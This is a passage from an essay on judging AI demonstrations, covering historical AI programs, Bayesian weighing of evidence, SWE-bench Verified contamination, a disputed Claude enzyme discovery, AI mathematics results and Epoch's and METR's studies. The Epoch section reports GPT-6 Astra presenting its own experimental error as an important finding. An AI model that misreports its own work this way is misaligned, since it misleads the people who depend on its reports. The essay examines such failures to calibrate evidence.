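Deep Blue supports Mitchell's argument, because its chess search did not grow into a general system. AlphaZero's success at Go was also weak evidence about work that has no fixed rules or clear winner. GPT-3 is harder to reconcile with the argument. The description of it as a step towards general intelligence has held up, because later models with the same basic design can do a far wider range of tasks.

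That doesn't refute the warning, which is only about what people can infer from an early success. But believers in GPT-3 had seen a trend of improvement across many models, not just one success. The trend was good evidence that the next model would be better, though not that continuing it would produce general intelligence. Mitchell doubted that the path there was clear and mentioned common sense as the traditional obstacle. Language models have since progressed further than that doubt might have led a reader to expect.

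Researchers who dismissed TD-Gammon as a special case avoided the first-step fallacy of mistaking it for a step towards general AI, but they overlooked a method that later worked on many other games.

### Two demonstrations that led to little

Looking only at famous successes can't show whether failures had the same features, so Universe, which OpenAI released in December 2016, is a useful comparison. According to MIT Technology Review's *New Tool Lets AI Learn to Do Almost Anything on a Computer* (2016), it let AI programs practise on more than a thousand games and on desktop software such as web browsers. The agents used a virtual keyboard and mouse.

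OpenAI aimed to build a single agent that could use its past experience to master unfamiliar environments quickly. This would be "a major step towards general intelligence", it said in a post quoted in Dice Insights' *Taking A.I. to School with OpenAI* (2016). Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI, wrote in *Issue 19* of his newsletter, Import AI, that he hoped Universe would advance reinforcement learning as large datasets had advanced other parts of AI (Clark, 2016).

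No such agent came out of Universe, and OpenAI later abandoned it. Andrej Karpathy, who had worked on a web-browsing agent for the project, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025 that the attempt was "extremely early". An agent with no prior knowledge will almost never book a flight by clicking at random, so it had almost no rewards to learn from, the same problem DQN had in Montezuma's Revenge.

Universe was broad and attracted attention, but it was a collection of tasks, so it gave no evidence that any particular method would improve with scale. Its goal was reasonable, since agents can now operate web browsers after first learning from text.

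Watson failed in a different way. It beat two champions at the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, a result as prominent as any of the six. IBM called it "a first step into cognitive systems", and one of the company's executives said that it could read all the world's healthcare texts in seconds, as Mitchell recounts. IBM's medical products did not live up to this, and it sold much of its Watson health business in 2022. Watson had won at a single game, with a great deal of engineering specific to that game. Its record fits the view that a high score on one task is weak evidence of wider ability, but TD-Gammon is a counterexample, since its high score was also on one task.

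### What six cases cannot establish

With so few cases, some feature is likely to look predictive by chance. If each of the first six features in the table were decided by a separate coin toss for each program, there would be about a 77% chance that at least one feature would match later influence, or its opposite, in five or more of the six cases.

The cases are not independent either. DQN built on TD-Gammon, and David Silver worked on MC-AIXI, DQN and AlphaZero. If several programs succeeded for a shared reason, counting them separately exaggerates the evidence. The features also occurred together. GPT-3 improved smoothly, handled many tasks and needed no simulator, so its success can't show which of these mattered most.

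The verdicts also depend on when someone makes them. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, an early neural network, to lead to a computer that could walk, talk and be conscious. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that perceptrons could solve only a very limited range of problems. In 1975 the perceptron would have been an obvious example of a demonstration that led to little, but it is now known as an ancestor of deep learning. Similarly, TD-Gammon would have looked like a minor success as late as 2010.

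The two comparison cases do not solve the selection problem, because they were themselves chosen for having disappointed people. To estimate how often improvement with scale leads to something important, a researcher would have to list every learning program published in a given year, record what each one showed at the time, and follow all of them for decades.

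## How to read an agent demonstration today

Six old cases are not enough to estimate how likely a new demonstration is to lead to further progress, but they suggest six things to find out before judging its importance.

1. Who chose the tasks? Other people had designed the Atari games, so DeepMind could not tailor them to DQN.
2. How many attempts did it take? The AutoGPT videos of April 2023 showed successes, and nobody counted the failures.
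3. How much did people help? MC-AIXI's designers chose its memory and planning limits separately for most of its problems.
4. What did it cost? AlphaZero's four hours of chess training needed 5,000 specialised chips.
5. Did an earlier model fail the same test? GPT-3's two-digit sums were news because the next-largest model got only about half of them right.
6. What happens on unseen tasks? KataGo was superhuman until someone played a strategy that it had never met in training.

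### How far one result should move a belief

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new method will extend to many other tasks. A company then shows the method succeeding at one task. If a method that will extend would succeed at it 90% of the time, and a method that won't would succeed 60% of the time, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

(0.2 × 0.9)/(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18/0.66 = 27%

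The figure hardly moves, because most dead ends would have passed too. Now suppose the company uses a harder test, which a method that will extend passes 60% of the time and one that won't passes only 10% of the time. A pass gives

(0.2 × 0.6)/(0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12/0.20 = 60%

Good methods fail the harder test more often than the easier one, but passing it is much stronger evidence, because good methods are 6 times as likely as dead ends to pass it, compared with 1.5 times for the easier test. Failing it would lower the reader's estimate of the chance that the method is good from 20% to 10%, which is far from proof that the method is a dead end.

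A success can be very weak evidence if the company picked it from many attempts. Suppose the company tries the method on twenty tasks as hard as that one and announces only a success. Even a dead end would succeed at least once in twenty independent tries 88% of the time, so the announcement should raise the reader's estimate only from 20% to about 22%.

Nobody knows the true pass rates for a real demonstration, so the result is only as accurate as the guesses. The calculation is still useful for identifying what two people disagree about. Pollack and Blair, for example, admired TD-Gammon but thought backgammon was so well suited to self-play that even a poor learning method would do well. In these terms, they thought the pass rate for dead ends was high.

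### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

A test can also become weaker evidence over time. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An agent edits the project's code, and automatic tests check whether the problem is fixed. OpenAI helped create this version in 2024 by having programmers screen the problems, and it became the usual way to compare coding agents. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that the benchmark no longer measured progress among the most advanced models.

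One reason was that models had seen some of the problems in training. The projects and their programmers' fixes are public, and OpenAI found that leading models could reproduce some of those fixes from memory.

The other reason was that many of the tests were faulty. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its models often failed and found that the tests for at least 59% of them rejected working solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If all the other problems were sound, an agent that always wrote correct code but had never seen the expected answers would score about 84%. A higher score might therefore come from remembering those answers rather than from programming better.

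The benchmark was useful when agents solved a small share of the problems, because a rise from 20% to 40% was too large for faulty tests to explain. Once agents solved most of the problems, a gain of a few points could come from either better agents or faulty tests.

### The enzyme search

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude agents had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme's gene sits beside a long run of repeated DNA that resembles the repeats in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the agents as working "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

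*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the team wrote one research brief, asking the agents to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents then ran for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. They scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and sent people 19 reports to review.

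The discovery came from a detour, when an agent reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme noticed a repeating pattern. Before reporting it, the agent checked how many repeats there were, whether they resembled any known system, and what other researchers had published. A brief of this kind probably could not have told the agent to do that.

People still chose the type of enzyme, one that had been worth studying before, and decided which of the 19 reports to pursue. They also ran the laboratory tests, which showed that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. The team has not shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system does, so its importance is unknown.

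The dispute is about whether the agents had more help than this. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026, CNN) reports the objections of Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen. He called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot read them, according to *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), The Irish Times' reprint of a *New York Times* article.

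If people steered the agents towards the repeats, the discovery is still valid but is poor evidence that agents can do research alone. If the Copenhagen work somehow reached the model, the agents had in effect seen the answer, as with SWE-bench Verified. If two groups looking for the same kind of enzyme found the same thing independently, the overlap counts in Claude's favour, because it found in a day something that specialists also thought worth pursuing. The public evidence doesn't settle which of these happened. A full record of the brief, and of any earlier searches that found nothing, would help more than further statements from either side.

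Press accounts were less cautious. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, *Smithsonian*, 2026) called the work a major advancement because the AI had made the discovery "mostly on its own".

The amount of help varies a lot even among Anthropic's own biology projects. In one, Claude designed proteins that attach to a chosen target. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that Claude had about 16,000 words of instructions, established design software and up to 12,500 hours of graphics-chip time. In another, Anthropic reports that even the strongest agents made too many mistakes when fetching virus sequences from a public database. Their accuracy rose to nearly 100% once the researchers gave them a tool that always fetches the data the same way. An agent with that tool is useful, but some of its reliability comes from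 the people who built the tool.

### Thirty-two famous problems

The mathematical results of 2026 are much stronger evidence. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. The most resolved in any earlier year was four, and fewer than 32 were resolved from 1992 to 2025, an average of less than one a year.

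This count is convincing because the problems are the ones mathematicians mention most, and no AI company chose them. A company that announces 32 solved problems may have chosen easy ones. The ranking also helps answer two questions that Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* raises about any solved problem, which are whether it matters and how hard people had tried to solve it before. Mathematicians have probably tried hard to solve a problem that appears in hundreds of papers.

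Memorisation is also a poor explanation, since an open problem has no published solution to memorise. The models do draw on published techniques, but a large part of what mathematicians do is apply known techniques where nobody had thought to use them. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick of his own in two OpenAI solutions to problems that "could not be farther apart".

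djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results over the previous decade. So AI is not mainly finding counterexamples, which can be easier than proving that something always holds.

The count is less informative about attempts, cost and human help, and it includes problems that people solved with heavy use of AI. OpenAI's 6 October release of work on 372 open problems is a better source on these. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model succeeded on roughly 9%. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of the 4,000, and most of the rest as special cases. Within days it withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen others.

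Each result took about three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost the same, OpenAI spent about eleven times that for every success, or $1,100 to $11,000. That is still very cheap for an answer to a question that specialists had failed to answer. The most famous result in the release narrowed the strip known to contain the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. It did not come from the standard procedure and probably cost far more.

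OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so it is hard to judge how much the company contributed. But the models may not need much help. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, the mathematician Dave Anderson (2026) says it is often enough to give a model a link to the problem and a few words of encouragement, then wait an hour or two.

All this may still prove useful. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results but had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find some. The results don't show that a model which can do this can do any other intellectual work. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls such results an "existence proof". They establish that AI can make important contributions to mathematics, but leave open how it performs where nobody can check an answer so cleanly.

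### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested models on the kind of work its staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics. Graders used a list of requirements for each task, and meeting all of them would mean Epoch could hand the task over to a model (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In the October round, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Every piece of work would have needed revision or been rejected if an employee had submitted it.

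A model that scores 65% may have met only the easier requirements, so the score does not show how close it is to replacing anyone. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set the limit on the length of their answers too low. As a result, 22% of the runs produced no answer, and GPT-6 Astra reported this as an important finding about the models.

In November, none of six newer models met the standard on any task. Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the main finding. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so asking a model to check its own work would not have solved the problem. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data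 centre.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that most benchmarks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole job. These tasks are less self-contained, but they come from one small organisation, and Epoch had already removed one of them, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first try. Epoch now partly automates that task. If every task is removed once a model masters it, models will always fail the test, however much they improve.

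The test's results over time are more informative than any single round. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, the researcher Anson Ho proposed picking real tasks and retesting them regularly. The agents he tried failed all the tasks he picked. Later models could do the charts. If the October and November scores are comparable, Claude gained 17 points from one version to the next.

Model rankings also depend on the choice of tasks. When Lee broke down the scores in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's overall index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 at software engineering. The GDPx benchmark covers eleven fields where its creators expect the best models to matter most, including chip design and law, and deliberately leaves out industries such as government and real estate. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating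 Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on this benchmark too, despite being weak at software engineering. A software company and a law firm could sensibly choose different models based on the same results.

### What happened when METR timed developers

A controlled trial gives reason to doubt that users' impressions are a better guide than benchmarks. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose for each task whether they could use AI tools. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

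The trial tested early 2025 tools with programmers who had little need of them because they already knew the code. METR began a follow-up later that year and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI. The uncertainty was large, with a range from 38% less time to 9% more. Newly recruited programmers took about 4% less time, which was also compatible with no effect.

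METR considered these figures unreliable and probably too low. By then the tools had become so popular that it was difficult to measure how useful they were. Many participants had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI, and those were probably the tasks where AI helped most.

The original result shows how wrong people can be about their own speed, which is a reason to be cautious about similar estimates today. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) guesses that AI makes them about 50% more productive at mathematics, even though it often does in minutes what used to take hours. This gap is plausible because proving things is only part of the work, and AI is still bad at some of the other parts. If AI made half of a job ten times faster and left the other half alone, the job would take 55% as long. But nobody timed dynomight, so the true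 gain could be larger or smaller.

### Two opposite mistakes

The developer trial was fair evidence about AI tools in early 2025. Citing it in late 2026 to argue that AI does not help programmers would be an underreaction, like dismissing language models in a loop because AutoGPT kept repeating its searches. The warning is even clearer in mathematics. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, recalls that three years earlier, AI systems could not reliably add two numbers. People who mocked them for it were right about what the systems could do at the time, but anyone who took the failures as a sign of what language models would never do was wrong within three years.

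The opposite mistake is to expect reliable work after one striking success. Anderson suggests GPT-6 Astra, among other models, for solving open problems, but the same model mistook its own badly designed experiment for a discovery. A person who could solve open problems would almost certainly not make that error, so our experience of people misleads us here. Mitchell's warning about Go and charades also applies to different tasks within the same office.

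It would be a mistake for a manager to give an agent a client's accounts because it had proved a theorem, or to ban all agents because one got the accounts wrong. A more sensible approach would be to test the agent on twenty old sets of accounts with known answers, count the errors and the time spent correcting them, and repeat the test with each new model. Twenty successes would not prove that the agent was safe, since one that fails one time in twenty would still pass all twenty 36% of the time.

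### How much the old cases can support

Some of this advice does not depend on the six programs, which only provide examples of it. Hidden failures, for instance, make a success less impressive because counting them lowers the success rate.

The lessons about what leads to progress are weaker, because they come from a few related programs and were drawn in hindsight. The best of them is that a method spreads where the practice and scores it needs are available. This fits the recent success in mathematics, where a computer can check many of the proofs. The cases are least useful for predicting timing. TD-Gammon's approach took about twenty years to return to prominence, while language models in a loop became useful within about two years.

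One could reasonably object that current agents have too little in common with these programs for the comparison to help. TD-Gammon, DQN and AlphaZero each learned a task from scratch, and researchers argued about whether the method would work on anything else. Today the same family of models proves theorems, searches for enzymes and writes software, which has settled much of that argument. The results are also valuable in themselves, whereas nobody needed another strong backgammon player. djbinder points out that mathematics is cumulative and that a proved theorem stays proved, whether or not the method extends to anything else. On this view, the mathematical results have no precedent in the history of science, and even the nearest analogue, AlphaGo, is not very close.

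New agents also arrive faster now. Researchers had years to study TD-Gammon before a better program came along, but METR's developer trial was out of date within months. A reader who waits for a controlled test may always be judging the previous generation of agents.

This objection is a good reason not to use the old cases to forecast. A twenty-year delay that began in the 1990s, when few laboratories could afford a larger network, is almost no guide to an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars on computing. The objection is a weaker reason to give up the six questions, because they concern the quality of evidence rather than the design of the program. The enzyme dispute is about human help and possible exposure to the answer, and the faults in SWE-bench Verified would have misled people about any kind of agent. Epoch's results also suggest that researchers, who once argued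 over whether a method would extend from one game to another, now argue over whether it extends from well-defined problems to a job.

The comparison is weakest for agents that do research on AI itself. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents now write much of the code for their successors, whereas DQN could not improve the next version of itself. The history of the six programs does not show how much this will speed up progress.
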